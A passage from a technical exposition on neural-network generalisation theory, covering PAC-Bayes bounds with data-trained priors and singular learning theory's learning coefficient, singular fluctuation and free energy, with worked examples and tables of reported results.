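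On MNIST, with a network of 1.2 million parameters, a prior trained on part of the data gave a bound of 0.233, compared with 0.325 for a prior fixed in advance. On CIFAR-10, with the largest network, which had 13.2 million parameters, the trained prior gave a bound of 0.757, while the fixed prior gave a vacuous one. These guarantees are far weaker than those from splitting the data, but they cover all of training, including the part that produced the prior.

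Wu and colleagues found another solution. Let π be a prior trained on the first part of the data and ρ the final posterior. They write the loss of ρ as

L(ρ) = [L(ρ) − γL(π)] + γL(π),

where γ is a number such as ½. The second part of the data gives a bound on the bracket, with π as the prior. Because the errors of the two classifiers partly cancel, the bracket can be easier to estimate than L(ρ) alone. To bound the last term, they treat π as a posterior relative to an earlier prior. A posterior may depend on the data, so this step can use every example. They can then split the first part again and repeat the argument.

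They tested this on MNIST with eight stages, each starting from the posterior of the previous stage. The final bound was 0.158, compared with 0.408 for an ordinary split into halves and 0.192 for a more refined split that bounds the difference from a reference classifier. On Fashion-MNIST, the bounds were 0.242, 0.440 and 0.342, in the same order. The comparison is fair within their set-up, but their networks and training were modest, and other groups had already reached bounds below 0.02 on MNIST with an ordinary split.

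Their records also show how far the distribution over weights moved at each stage. Multiplying the reported ratios by the sample sizes gives approximate values in nats:

| Stage | New examples | KL from previous stage (nats) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 469 | 540 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 469 | 1,850 | 21.5% |
| 3 | 937 | 770 | 14.6% |
| 4 | 1,875 | 290 | 12.0% |
| 5 | 3,750 | 110 | 11.1% |
| 6 | 7,500 | 50 | 10.4% |
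| 7 | 15,000 | 36 | 9.9% |
| 8 | 30,000 | 18 | 9.7% |

The last 30,000 examples moved the distribution about a hundredth as far as the 469 examples of the second stage. Part of this decline comes from the method, because the training objective at each stage penalises distance from the previous stage's distribution. But test error and KL level off together, as we would expect if little remained to learn.

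The early moves have little effect on the final bound. With γ = ½, the bound from the first stage has a weight of 1/128.

### Does the bound explain why the network generalises?

Lotfi and colleagues object to trained priors. They measured the error of the prior alone, without any further training, on the examples it had not seen. Applying an elementary bound for held-out data to this error gave guarantees on CIFAR-10 that matched or beat the data-dependent PAC-Bayes bounds of earlier papers. The prior had already learned the task, and a PAC-Bayes bound accounts only for the change from prior to posterior, so it could not explain how the prior had come to generalise.

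The held-out bound is hard to improve on when data are plentiful. With 30,000 unseen images and 95% confidence, the elementary version, Hoeffding's inequality, adds only 0.7 percentage points to the measured error. If the posterior equals the prior, the KL divergence between them is zero and PAC-Bayes gives essentially the same guarantee. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) note in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* that a standard PAC-Bayes bound then differs from the Chernoff bound, a common test-set bound, only by a small additional term.

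Trained priors can come close to this limit in practice. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, leave them out because, in CIFAR-10 results they cite, the posterior hardly moved from its prior and performed no better than it. They conclude that the method had become a train-test split with added complications.

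One argument for these bounds is that they cover a posterior trained on all the data. A held-out test set can certify only the network trained on the remaining examples, and that guarantee no longer applies if the network is retrained on everything.

Foong and colleagues compared PAC-Bayes bounds with test-set bounds on tasks with 30 to 60 examples each. They used artificial tasks with one input and two classes so that they could tune a separate learning algorithm for each bound on 80,000 practice tasks. When the prior was trained on 40% of the data, the best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound. A test-set bound based on the exact binomial distribution was tighter still, but the classifier it certified after training on 40% of the data had roughly twice the true error of the PAC-Bayes classifier.

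This reply is convincing with 30 examples but much less so with 60,000, where holding out a few thousand images for testing loses little. It also fails when the posterior equals the prior, because the remaining data then have not improved the classifier.

Dziugaite and colleagues give a different reply. They agree that anyone who only wants a tight guarantee should train on most of the data and hold out a small test set. But they call a test-set bound "useless for understanding", because it certifies that a classifier generalises without connecting this to any property of the algorithm or the data. Their experiments make such a connection by measuring how well the first part of the data predicts where SGD will end. This is a real finding about SGD, but it concerns the later part of training, so it does not address Lotfi's objection about the earlier part.

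Lotfi and colleagues prefer a prior fixed in advance that favours weights with short descriptions, because they want to explain all of the learning. They train a network within a small random subspace of its parameters and round the coordinates to a few values, so the KL is roughly the length of the compressed network. The resulting bounds are the weaker ones in the table of five datasets, but the penalty covers everything the network learned from its training data. Networks trained on images with shuffled pixels or shuffled labels compressed less well, so compressed size distinguishes real labels from random ones, which the parameter count could not do in Zhang's experiment.

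### Complexity relative to what has already been learned

The KL divergence can be read as a description length. Suppose a sender transmits weights drawn from the posterior Q, using a code designed for the prior P. The KL is the average length of the message, minus the saving available because any draw from Q will do. When P has been trained on half the data, the code already reflects that half, and the message only has to describe the update. The KL then measures complexity relative to what the prior already contains, so the same Q can have a large KL from one prior and a small KL from another.

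In Lampert and colleagues' MNIST results, the total penalty was about 8,200 nats with a prior fixed in advance and about 1,500 with the privately trained prior. Of those 1,500 nats, 1,224 accounted for the prior's dependence on the data, which left fewer than 300 for the move from prior to posterior. These figures are upper limits. A bound based on split data would have included only a term for the move from prior to posterior, and its penalty would have looked small because most of the learning had already happened when the prior was trained.

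A relative measure of complexity is less affected by an overly wide prior than the total is. Training the prior on part of the data removes most of the penalty for that excess width, as does taking the difference between successive free energies.

The width of the posterior remains arbitrary. A posterior concentrated on a single weight vector has infinite KL divergence from any continuous prior, so researchers who start from a trained network must choose how much noise to add to its weights. The KL depends on that choice as well as on the network. A Bayesian posterior has a definite width, and for large n singular learning theory expresses the size of its KL in terms of the learning coefficient.

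## How does singular learning theory define complexity when parameters are redundant?

Singular learning theory measures complexity by the precision needed to specify a good solution, without assuming that the loss is bowl-shaped around its minimum. This measure, the learning coefficient λ, equals d/2 in a regular model with d parameters, but it can be more than a hundred times smaller in a highly redundant network.

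### Where the quadratic approximation fails

Near the minimum of a regular model, the excess loss is approximately ½(h₁w₁² + … + h_d w_d²), where the w's are distances from the minimum along the eigenvectors of the Hessian H, and the h's are the corresponding eigenvalues. The parameters with excess loss below ε fill an ellipsoid whose half-width in direction j is √(2ε/h_j), so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2)/√(det H). The exponent d/2 leads to the BIC penalty. The determinant adds ½ log det H to the free energy, and some researchers have used log det H to measure how sharp a minimum is.

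If an eigenvalue of the Hessian H is zero, the ellipsoid becomes infinitely long and log det H becomes minus infinity. The true region is finite because higher-order terms in the loss or the edge of the prior limit it, but the Hessian captures neither.

At the centre of the fair coin's cross, the whole Hessian is zero, so leaving out the flat directions does not help. Lau and colleagues accept the determinant formula only for very mild degeneracy. They also question the normal distributions that PAC-Bayes calculations often place around a trained network, because the low-loss region of a singular model can have a very different shape.

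### The volume of good parameters

Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters near a minimum whose excess loss is below ε. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, c is a positive constant, and the multiplicity m is a positive integer. When m = 1, the logarithm drops out, and each halving of ε takes λ more bits of precision. The one-parameter coin took half a bit per halving, so its λ is ½.

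Three losses, each with two weights, show how λ can vary while the number of parameters stays the same. Each loss has its minimum at the origin, and the weights lie between −1 and 1.

| Excess loss | Hessian at the origin | V(ε) | λ | Share of the square with excess loss below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | positive definite | πε | 1 | 0.008% |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | zero | 3.71 ε^(1/2) | ½ | 0.9% |
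| w₁²w₂⁴ | zero | 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2) | ¼ | 19% |

For w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of radius √ε. For w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, it is a rounded square with a width proportional to ε^(1/4). The rounded square keeps its shape as it shrinks, so its area is proportional to ε^(1/2).

The excess loss w₁²w₂⁴ is below ε when |w₁| is less than √ε/w₂². If |w₂| is below ε^(1/4), this holds for every w₁ in the square, giving a strip of area 4ε^(1/4). For larger |w₂|, it holds for an interval of w₁ values of length 2√ε/w₂². Integrating this length from ε^(1/4) to 1 and doubling the result to include negative w₂ gives 4ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The total volume is therefore 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2), and the first term dominates when ε is small.

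The Hessian is zero at the origin for both w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴, so it cannot distinguish them. But the part of the square where the function is within a tolerance of 0.0001 is about twenty times as large for w₁²w₂⁴ as for w₁⁴ + w₂⁴. A sum is small only if both terms are small, so the exponents of its terms add to give ¼ + ¼ = ½. A product is small if either factor is small, so its exponent is the smaller of its factors' exponents. These are ½ for w₁² and ¼ for w₂⁴, so λ = ¼ for the product.

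When two factors of a product tie for the smallest exponent, V(ε) gains a logarithmic factor. For example, the two-weight model of a fair coin has an excess loss of about a²b²/8 near the centre of the cross, where a = b = 0. Both factors have exponent ½, so λ = ½ and m = 2, and V(ε) is proportional to √ε · log(1/ε).

### The zeta function and resolution of singularities

Watanabe's formal definition uses a zeta function:

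ζ(z) = ∫ (L(w) − L0)^z φ(w) dw,

where L(w) is the population loss and φ is the prior. The integral converges for positive z, and the resulting function extends to negative z except at certain points, called poles, where it becomes infinite. The largest pole is at −λ, and m is its order, meaning that near the pole ζ grows like 1/(z + λ)^m.

The poles carry the same information as the volumes. If V(t) is proportional to t^λ, the amount of parameter space with excess loss close to t is proportional to t^(λ−1). Integrating t^z · t^(λ−1) from 0 to 1 gives 1/(z + λ), which has a pole at −λ. For w₁²w₂⁴ with a flat prior on the square, the zeta function is

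ζ(z) = 1 / [(2z + 1)(4z + 1)].

It has poles at −½ and −¼. The larger is −¼, so λ = ¼, in agreement with the volume.

That calculation was easy because the loss is a product of powers. Resolution of singularities changes coordinates until any analytic loss takes this form near its minimum. (A function is analytic if a convergent power series describes it around every point.) The basic step, called a blow-up, replaces a point with the set of directions through it, which separates branches that cross there.

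For w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, set w₁ = u and w₂ = uv. The loss becomes u⁴(1 + v⁴), and since 1 + v⁴ is never zero, only u⁴ matters near u = 0. The change of coordinates multiplies areas by |u|. A second set of coordinates, with w₁ and w₂ swapped, covers the directions this one misses.

In general, each new coordinate u_j appears in the loss with some power 2k_j and in the stretching factor with some power h_j. The learning coefficient is the smallest value of

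(h_j + 1) / (2k_j),

and m is the largest number of coordinates that tie for it at one point. For w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ this gives (1 + 1)/4 = ½. Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable coordinates always exist. One consequence is that λ is always a rational number.

Finding the coordinates is usually very hard, but with two parameters we can find λ graphically. We mark the point (i, j) for each term w₁^i w₂^j in the loss, shade everything above and to the right of each marked point, and fill in the region to make it convex. If the diagonal enters the region at (δ, δ), then λ = 1/δ. For the three losses in the table, δ is 1, 2 and 4.

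The shortcut can fail when the terms partly cancel. For (w₁ − w₂)², it gives λ = 1, but the correct value is ½ because only the difference between the weights matters. Using w₁ − w₂ as a coordinate fixes this. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, present an algorithm that finds λ exactly for any polynomial in two variables in a bounded number of steps. They used it on small networks that repeat the same weights in every layer and found that adding layers can lower λ.

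### The free energy formula

Watanabe's central result is that

F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder,

where L_n(w₀) is the training loss at a best parameter w₀. The remainder is random, but it does not grow with n. For a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the BIC penalty.

The logarithmic terms follow from the volume formula by the argument that Bialek and colleagues used for regular models. Parameters whose excess loss is far above 1/n contribute almost nothing to the prior average of e^(−n × excess loss), so the average is roughly the share of the prior with excess loss below 1/n. That share is proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). With a million examples, λ log n is 13.8 nats for w₁² + w₂², 6.9 for w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and 3.5 for w₁²w₂⁴, while the BIC penalty is 13.8 nats for all three.

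This argument uses the population loss, but the posterior depends on the noisy training loss. The formula therefore needs a condition called relatively finite variance. All the best parameters must make the same predictions, and when a parameter's average excess loss is small, the mean square of its loss difference from w₀ on individual examples must be at most proportional to that excess. A parameter with an excess loss of 1/n then differs from w₀ by about one nat in total loss over the sample, with noise of a similar size, so the noise affects only the bounded remainder.

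To see why the best parameters must make the same predictions, suppose a coin is fair but the model allows only w = 0.3 or w = 0.7. Both have the same population loss, but their losses on each toss differ by 0.85 nats, with the outcome determining which is lower. After 10,000 tosses, their total losses typically differ by about 85 nats, so this random difference is much larger than the log n term, which is only 9.2.

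The usual statement of the theorem also assumes independent examples, a bounded parameter space, a prior that is positive at the best parameters, and a log-likelihood that is analytic in the parameters. Lau and colleagues stress that these assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. Relatively finite variance holds automatically when the model contains the true distribution, but they say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for networks trained on real data.

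### The coefficient around one network

A model can have many best parameters, and λ can differ between them. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, every point with w₂ = 0 has λ = ¼, including the origin. At a point such as w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0.5, the loss rises as w₁² and λ is ½. The global learning coefficient is the smallest of these values, because the region where the volume shrinks most slowly contains almost all of the low-loss volume as the loss threshold approaches its minimum.

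The local learning coefficient λ(w*) applies the same definition within a small ball around one parameter w*. It requires only that w* be a minimum within the ball, so it also applies to a network that is not the best the model could achieve. The free energy of the ball is nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n to leading order, if no equally good parameter in the ball has a smaller λ.

At the centre of the fair coin's cross, where two valleys meet, λ is ½, the same as along the arms. The crossing changes only the multiplicity. In some informal accounts, 2λ is described as the number of directions left after removing the free ones. That count would incorrectly give λ = 0 at the centre, because it would remove two directions where the valleys cross.

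The local coefficient λ stays the same if we replace the weights with smooth functions of them, provided we can also recover the old weights smoothly from the new ones. Such a change stretches small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so it can change V(ε) by a constant factor but cannot change its exponent. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) states the corresponding fact for analytic changes of coordinates. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten therefore does not change λ, although it changes the Hessian.

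A change of parameters must be smooth in both directions to guarantee that λ stays the same. If we write w = v³, the loss w² becomes v⁶, and λ falls from ½ to 1/6. The map from v to w is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, has infinite slope at zero. The two models can express the same functions, but specifying a good v takes less precision because a wider range of v gives a w close to zero.

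### Networks whose coefficient mathematicians have computed

The most extensive exact results are for deep linear networks, whose two-layer case statisticians call reduced-rank regression. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives a formula for the learning coefficient of these networks with any depth and any layer widths. The formula depends on the rank of the target matrix, which is the number of independent directions in its output.

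The following values come from that formula, for networks with ten inputs, ten outputs, ten units in each hidden layer and no bias terms (the constants that a layer can add to its output):

| Layers of weights | Parameters | Half the parameter count | λ, target matrix of full rank | λ, target matrix of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 5 | 500 | 250 | 50 | 30 |
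| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 27.5 |

All five networks express the same functions: multiplication by a ten-by-ten matrix. When the target has full rank, λ is 50 at every depth, half the number of entries in that matrix, so the extra layers add no complexity. When the target is zero, λ is below 50, which counting independent parameters cannot explain. A product of matrices is close to zero when its factors are moderately small, and more combinations of weights achieve this when there are more factors, so λ falls as layers are added, until there are ten.

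Aoyagi also allows a bias vector in each layer. Together, these vectors increase λ by only half the number of outputs, regardless of the number of layers, because they combine into a single shift of the output.

For networks with a curved activation function, most exact results cover a single hidden layer. In *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, Watanabe (2026) considers networks of S-shaped tanh units when the target is zero and the data contain only noise. With one input and one output, λ is roughly half the square root of the number of hidden units. Going from 100 hidden units to 10,000 raises the number of weights from 200 to 20,000, but raises λ only from 5 to 50.

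He then compares two ways of training a network with 100 inputs, 10,000 hidden units and 100 outputs. If the incoming weights stay fixed at random values, only the million outgoing weights can change. The model is regular, and λ = 500,000. If all two million weights can change, λ is at most about 13,737. Doubling the number of trainable weights reduces the complexity by a factor of at least 36. With fixed incoming weights, the output is close to zero only if all the outgoing weights are close to zero. When the incoming weights can also shrink, the hidden units' outputs can approach zero, so the outgoing weights can take a wider range of values while the network's output stays close to zero.

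This comparison favours redundancy because a target of zero makes every hidden unit unnecessary. The bound also assumes far more examples than hidden units, and it shows no advantage when there is one output and many inputs.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, March 2026) gives upper bounds for a wider class of activation functions and for targets that need some of the hidden units. It expresses its formula as a shopping problem. With one input, one output and a target of zero, the network's output is a power series in the input x, and every coefficient must be zero. Each coefficient is an item whose price is the exponent of x in its term. The budget is the number of incoming weights, and the shopper buys the cheapest items first, up to a limit set by the number of outgoing weights. The number of items bought, including fractions, is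 an upper bound on 2λ.

For ten tanh units, the total to divide among the terms of the power series is 10. The series for tanh contains only odd powers, so the terms require 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The first three use 9, and the remaining 1 covers a seventh of the fourth, which gives λ ≤ 1.571, equal to Watanabe's exact value. For swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, the terms require 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and the bound is 1.75. Higher powers use more of the total because small incoming weights already make those terms tiny.

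When the target needs some of the hidden units, each weight attached to them adds ½ to the bound, as in a regular model. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), which studies fine-tuning large networks by training products of small matrices, similarly separates regular and singular directions.

The surplus units can be redundant because they have zero weights or because they share the incoming weights of a needed unit. Kurumadani computes a bound for each arrangement. For tanh networks with one input and one output, the bound is smaller for shared weights when there are up to nine surplus units, and for zero weights when there are more.

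With one input, the bounds match the exact values found in earlier work, but they can be loose with more inputs. For the two-layer linear network with ten units per layer and a target of zero, the bound is 50 and the true value is 37.5.

Mathematicians have also obtained exact coefficients for some mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines, Bayesian networks and factor analysis models. For networks such as ResNet18, the true value is unknown, and researchers estimate it by sampling weights around the trained network.

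### Dependence on the data, and the kink in ReLU

In a regular model, λ is d/2 whatever the data, but in a singular model it depends on the distribution that generated the data, as the two targets for the linear networks show. This is an advantage for a measure of complexity, since Zhang's random-label experiment ruled out any measure that ignores the data. It also means that nobody can look up λ and put it into BIC without already knowing the distribution the model is supposed to learn.

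The distribution of inputs usually affects λ less than the target does. Aoyagi proves that if the network's output is a polynomial in the inputs, and the inputs have a continuous, positive density over some region, the excess loss lies between two constant multiples of a sum of squared coefficient errors. Changing the density changes the constants but not λ. However, λ can change if the inputs leave out some directions. For example, if one input is always zero, its weights are redundant because they have no effect.

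A more serious difficulty is that λ can jump when the target barely changes. If the ten-layer linear network has a target of 0.001 times the identity matrix, and the inputs and noise have unit variance, then λ = 50 because the target has full rank. But predicting zero raises the expected loss by only 0.000005 nats per example, or 0.05 nats over 10,000 examples. At that sample size, the free energy is almost the same as for a target of zero, which has λ = 27.5, and λ = 50 describes the free energy only for much larger samples.

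*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts the theorem but argues that the approximation can have very large errors in high-dimensional networks with finite data, and that the exact formula requires the singularity to be exact. The objection is fair because the theorem gives no sample size at which the limit becomes accurate. The value of λ that describes a network at realistic sample sizes may therefore differ from the value in the limit.

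The theorem assumes an analytic loss, but a ReLU unit has a kink at zero, where no power series describes it. A kink can change the multiplicity even when λ stays the same. If we replace the fair coin's loss, proportional to w₁²w₂², with the smaller of w₁² and w₂², the best parameters form the same cross and λ is still ½. But V(ε) is now 8√ε − 4ε, without the logarithm, so the centre of the cross no longer has extra multiplicity.

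In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) uses a similar case to question whether the posterior will concentrate where valleys cross. He grants that smooth functions can approximate ReLU as closely as we like. However, λ describes the loss at vanishingly small tolerances, which is where an approximation differs from the original.

There are two partial answers. Aoyagi treats ReLU networks with one hidden layer by dividing the inputs into regions where each unit stays either on or off, so the network is linear within each region. Many modern networks use smooth activation functions such as swish, which Kurumadani's bounds cover.

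### Does λ measure simplicity or redundancy?

Skalse's main objection is that a low λ means many parameters give nearly the same function, which does not make the function simple. His example is a model with 15 weights that computes polynomials up to x⁴. The constant term is one weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and so on up to the coefficient of x⁴, which is a product of five. Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit the single data point (1, 1) perfectly. Skalse argues that x⁴, the more complicated solution, has the lower λ because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged.

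The volume definition does not support this. Suppose the inputs fill an interval, so that all five coefficients matter. A coefficient that must equal 1 confines the product of its weights to a band of width proportional to √ε, which adds ½ to λ. A coefficient that must equal 0 also adds ½, and it contributes a logarithmic factor to the volume if it is a product of two or more weights. So λ is 5/2 for both targets, 1 and x⁴. The multiplicity is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, which makes the constant slightly simpler by this definition.

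In his reply to Skalse, Murfet doubted the example but agreed that some model must behave as Skalse described. Lau and colleagues constructed one such model, a mixture of the identity function and a random lookup table. Near the lookup table, the excess loss grows as w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. Near the identity, it grows as (1 − w)², so λ = ½.

Lau and colleagues distinguish model complexity from model-independent complexity. The learning coefficient, λ, measures model complexity, which is how much information it takes to steer a particular model towards a solution. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a function, is an example of model-independent complexity. Lau and colleagues agree with Skalse that explaining a network's preference for simple functions by its preference for low λ would be circular.

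Skalse goes further and says that the theory "abstracts away from both the prior and the parameter-function map", the rule that turns weights into a function. Any prior that is positive at the best parameters does give the same λ, but he is wrong about the map, because λ is computed from it. Adding layers to a linear network changes only the map, and it can cut λ almost in half. The theory lacks a general result about which maps give simple functions a low λ.

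In the same exchange, Murfet said he thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with far more parameters than data can generalise at all, apart from doubts about large-sample limits, gradient descent and relatively finite variance. But he considers the existing results far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* similarly describes a gap between what people want explained and what the theory currently covers.

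Skalse's own explanation is that in neural networks, functions with short descriptions occupy exponentially more of parameter space than functions with long ones. One reply noted that this resembles the learning coefficient λ, which also measures how much of parameter space a solution occupies. But Skalse's account concerns the share of parameters that produce a function, while λ describes how quickly the share of nearly correct parameters shrinks as the tolerance tightens. A function can occupy a large volume at one tolerance and still have a high λ.

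Lau and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of complexity may be linked in real networks, because the weights act more like source code than like a dial that blends two ready-made functions. Skalse also thinks that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. Neither has a proof, and the lookup-table model shows that any proof would have to use a property specific to neural networks.

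## How much should a model change when data are added, according to singular learning theory?

In singular learning theory, two coefficients determine how strongly a Bayesian learner responds to additional data. After n examples, the learner's average loss on the next one is about L0 + λ/n, where L0 is the lowest loss the model can achieve and λ is the learning coefficient. Adding that example moves the posterior by about ν/n nats of KL divergence, where ν is the singular fluctuation. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, both coefficients equal d/2, where d is the number of parameters. In a singular model they usually differ, and when the sample grows by a large fraction, how far the posterior moves depends on both.

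### What do extra examples cost?

The average free energy is nL0 + λ log n, apart from terms that grow more slowly. Free energy is the running total of next-example losses, so k further examples cost

F_{n+k} − F_n ≈ kL0 + λ log(1 + k/n).

The part that contains λ depends only on the ratio of k to n. Doubling the data adds λ log 2, or 0.69λ nats, on top of the unavoidable loss, whether the sample grows from 1,000 to 2,000 or from a million to two million. For a single added example, the formula gives L0 + λ/n.

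The free energy formula leaves a bounded remainder that can be far larger than λ/n, so subtracting the approximation at one sample size from the approximation at the next may be inaccurate. In *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, Watanabe (2007) proves separately that the expected excess loss on the next example is λ/n, with an error that shrinks faster than 1/n. Adding up these excesses from n to n + k again gives λ log(1 + k/n), but without an unknown constant.

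He also tested the result by simulation, using two-layer linear networks with six inputs and six outputs. The target matrix had rank 3, so three hidden units were enough to represent it. Each training set had 500 examples, and he averaged the excess loss over 25 training sets:

| Hidden units | Parameters | Prediction from parameter count, d/(2n) | Prediction from λ/n | Measured excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
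| 3 | 36 | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 48 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| 6 | 72 | 0.072 | 0.034 | 0.035 |

Doubling the parameters raised the excess loss by 23%, not 100%. The measured values are 3% to 5% above λ/n, within the sampling error of 25 runs.

### Surprise and movement

A new example changes the posterior only if plausible parameters assign it different probabilities. If they all assign it the same probability, Bayes' rule leaves the posterior unchanged, however improbable the example. When the parameters disagree only slightly, the KL divergence between the old and new posteriors is about half the variance of the example's loss across the posterior.

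Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, measures this disagreement by the variance of each training example's loss across the posterior and sums these variances over the n examples. For ordinary Bayesian inference, the singular fluctuation ν is half the average of this sum over training sets, in the limit of large n.

After 1,000 tosses of the coin with a 0.7 probability of heads, 700 of which land heads, the posterior variance of w is 0.00021. A small change in w changes the loss on a head by 1/0.7 times as much, so that loss has a variance of 0.00021/0.49 = 0.00043. For a tail, the factor is 1/0.3 and the variance is 0.00021/0.09 = 0.0023. The variances add up to 0.3 over the 700 heads and 0.7 over the 300 tails, for a total of 1. ν is half this total, or ½, which equals d/2 for a model with one parameter.

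*The Loss Kernel* (2025) gives an equivalent definition of ν in terms of overfitting, as n/2 times the gap between the learner's loss on new examples and its loss on the training examples. This holds because λ and ν together determine four average losses. The learner can average its predicted probabilities over the posterior or predict with one parameter drawn at random from it, and either way the loss can be measured on new examples or on the training examples.

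| Prediction | Examples | n × average excess loss | Regular model, d = 18 | Tanh network, λ = 5.6, ν = 7.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | New | λ | 9 | 5.6 |
| One random draw | New | λ + ν | 18 | 13.5 |
| One random draw | Training | λ − ν | 0 | −2.3 |
| Pooled | Training | λ − 2ν | −9 | −10.2 |

The last column uses estimates from an experiment in Watanabe's 2010 paper. The network had three inputs, three tanh hidden units and three outputs, with 18 weights in total. The data came from a network with only one hidden unit. With 100 training sets of 200 examples each, the directly measured excess for pooled predictions on new examples was 5.3/n, compared with the 9/n expected from a regular model with 18 parameters.

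In this network ν is larger than λ, so the third row is negative. A network drawn from the posterior fits the training data better than the true network does, presumably because the surplus hidden units fit some of the noise. The surplus units therefore lower λ much more than they lower ν, the other measure of complexity.

Watanabe obtained his estimate of λ from a theorem about two losses. One is the excess loss on new examples, and the other is the excess loss in leave-one-out cross-validation, where the learner predicts each training example from all the others. For a given training set, the two add up to 2λ/n, apart from an error smaller than 1/n, even though each varies randomly from one training set to another. In the experiment, the sum had a standard deviation of 0.007, compared with 0.012 and 0.014 for the individual losses. The correlation between the losses was −0.85, so the training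 sets with the best cross-validation results tended to produce the worst predictions on new examples.

ν is useful because we can estimate it without knowing the true distribution. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) adds the summed variance, divided by n, to the pooled training loss. The summed variance is 2ν on average, so adding it changes the λ − 2ν in the last row to the λ in the first. WAIC therefore estimates the loss on new examples for both regular and singular models, and calculating it requires neither λ nor the number of parameters.

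### When the two coefficients come apart

Even in a regular model, λ and ν can differ if the model does not contain the true distribution. Suppose a learner estimates the mean of a set of measurements and assumes that the noise has variance 1, when the real variance is 4. The excess loss on the next measurement is 1/(2n), as usual for one parameter, so λ = ½. But each measurement moves the estimate twice as far as the learner expects. KL divergence grows with the square of the shift, so the posterior moves by 2/n nats per measurement, and ν = 2.

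*Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (2009) derives the corresponding losses for any regular model of this kind. In these formulas d/2 replaces λ, while ν can take other values. A measure of complexity based on how much the posterior moves would therefore depend as much on the assumption about the noise as on the number of parameters.

*Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (Plummer, 2025) describes λ as the rate of learning and ν as the softness that remains in the posterior afterwards. The distinction is helpful, but the paper's main identity is wrong. It treats the variance of the total loss as the sum of the variances of the individual losses, which ignores the correlations between them. When w rises for the coin, the loss on every head falls and the loss on every tail rises, so most of the change cancels in the total.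 The individual variances sum to 1 but the variance of the total is ½, so the identity gives ν = ¼ for the coin instead of ½.

The variance of the total loss measures a response to temperature rather than to added data. It is the rate at which the summed training loss, averaged over the posterior, rises with the temperature 1/β. From Watanabe's formulas, its expected value is λ + ν′, where ν′ is the rate at which ν changes with β at β = 1. He estimated ν′ at 3.6 for the tanh network, which gives an expected variance of 9.2. The network's complexity is therefore 5.6, 7.9 or 9.2, depending on whether we measure surprise, movement or the response to temperature. For a regular model that has 18 parameters and contains the true distribution, all three would be 9.

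### How far does the posterior move when the sample grows?

Let Q_n be the posterior after n examples and Q_αn the posterior after the first αn of them, where α is a fraction such as ½. Each is the prior times e^(−summed loss), divided by a normalising constant whose negative logarithm is the free energy. In the ratio of the two posteriors, the prior and the first αn examples cancel:

log [Q_n(w)/Q_αn(w)] = F_n − F_αn − S(w),

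where S(w) is the summed loss of w on the remaining (1 − α)n examples. Averaging both sides over Q_n gives the KL divergence:

KL(Q_n‖Q_αn) = F_n − F_αn − (the average of S over Q_n).

This identity is exact for every data set and every sample size. The free energy difference is the learner's loss when it predicts the remaining examples one at a time, each before seeing it. The average of S is the loss on the same examples after the posterior has been updated on them. The posterior therefore moves by the first loss minus the second.

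Now average over training sets. The loss in foresight is (1 − α)nL0 + λ log(1/α), from the cost of extra examples. For the loss in hindsight, we need the average training loss of a random draw from the posterior, which is L0 + (λ − ν)/n per example. The examples are independent and identically distributed, so the later ones have the same expected training loss as the earlier ones, and the (1 − α)n remaining examples together contribute (1 − α)nL0 + (1 − α)(λ − ν). The terms with L0 cancel, leaving

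expected KL ≈ λ log(1/α) − (1 − α)(λ − ν).

In a regular model that contains the true distribution, λ = ν = d/2, so the last term is zero and the KL divergence is (d/2) log(1/α).

We can check this directly for a regular model, because its posterior is close to normal, with variance proportional to 1/n. As the sample grows from αn to n, the narrowing of the posterior contributes (d/2)[log(1/α) − (1 − α)], and the shift of its centre contributes (d/2)(1 − α). These add up to (d/2) log(1/α), as expected. When the amount of data doubles, the shift accounts for 72% of the total.

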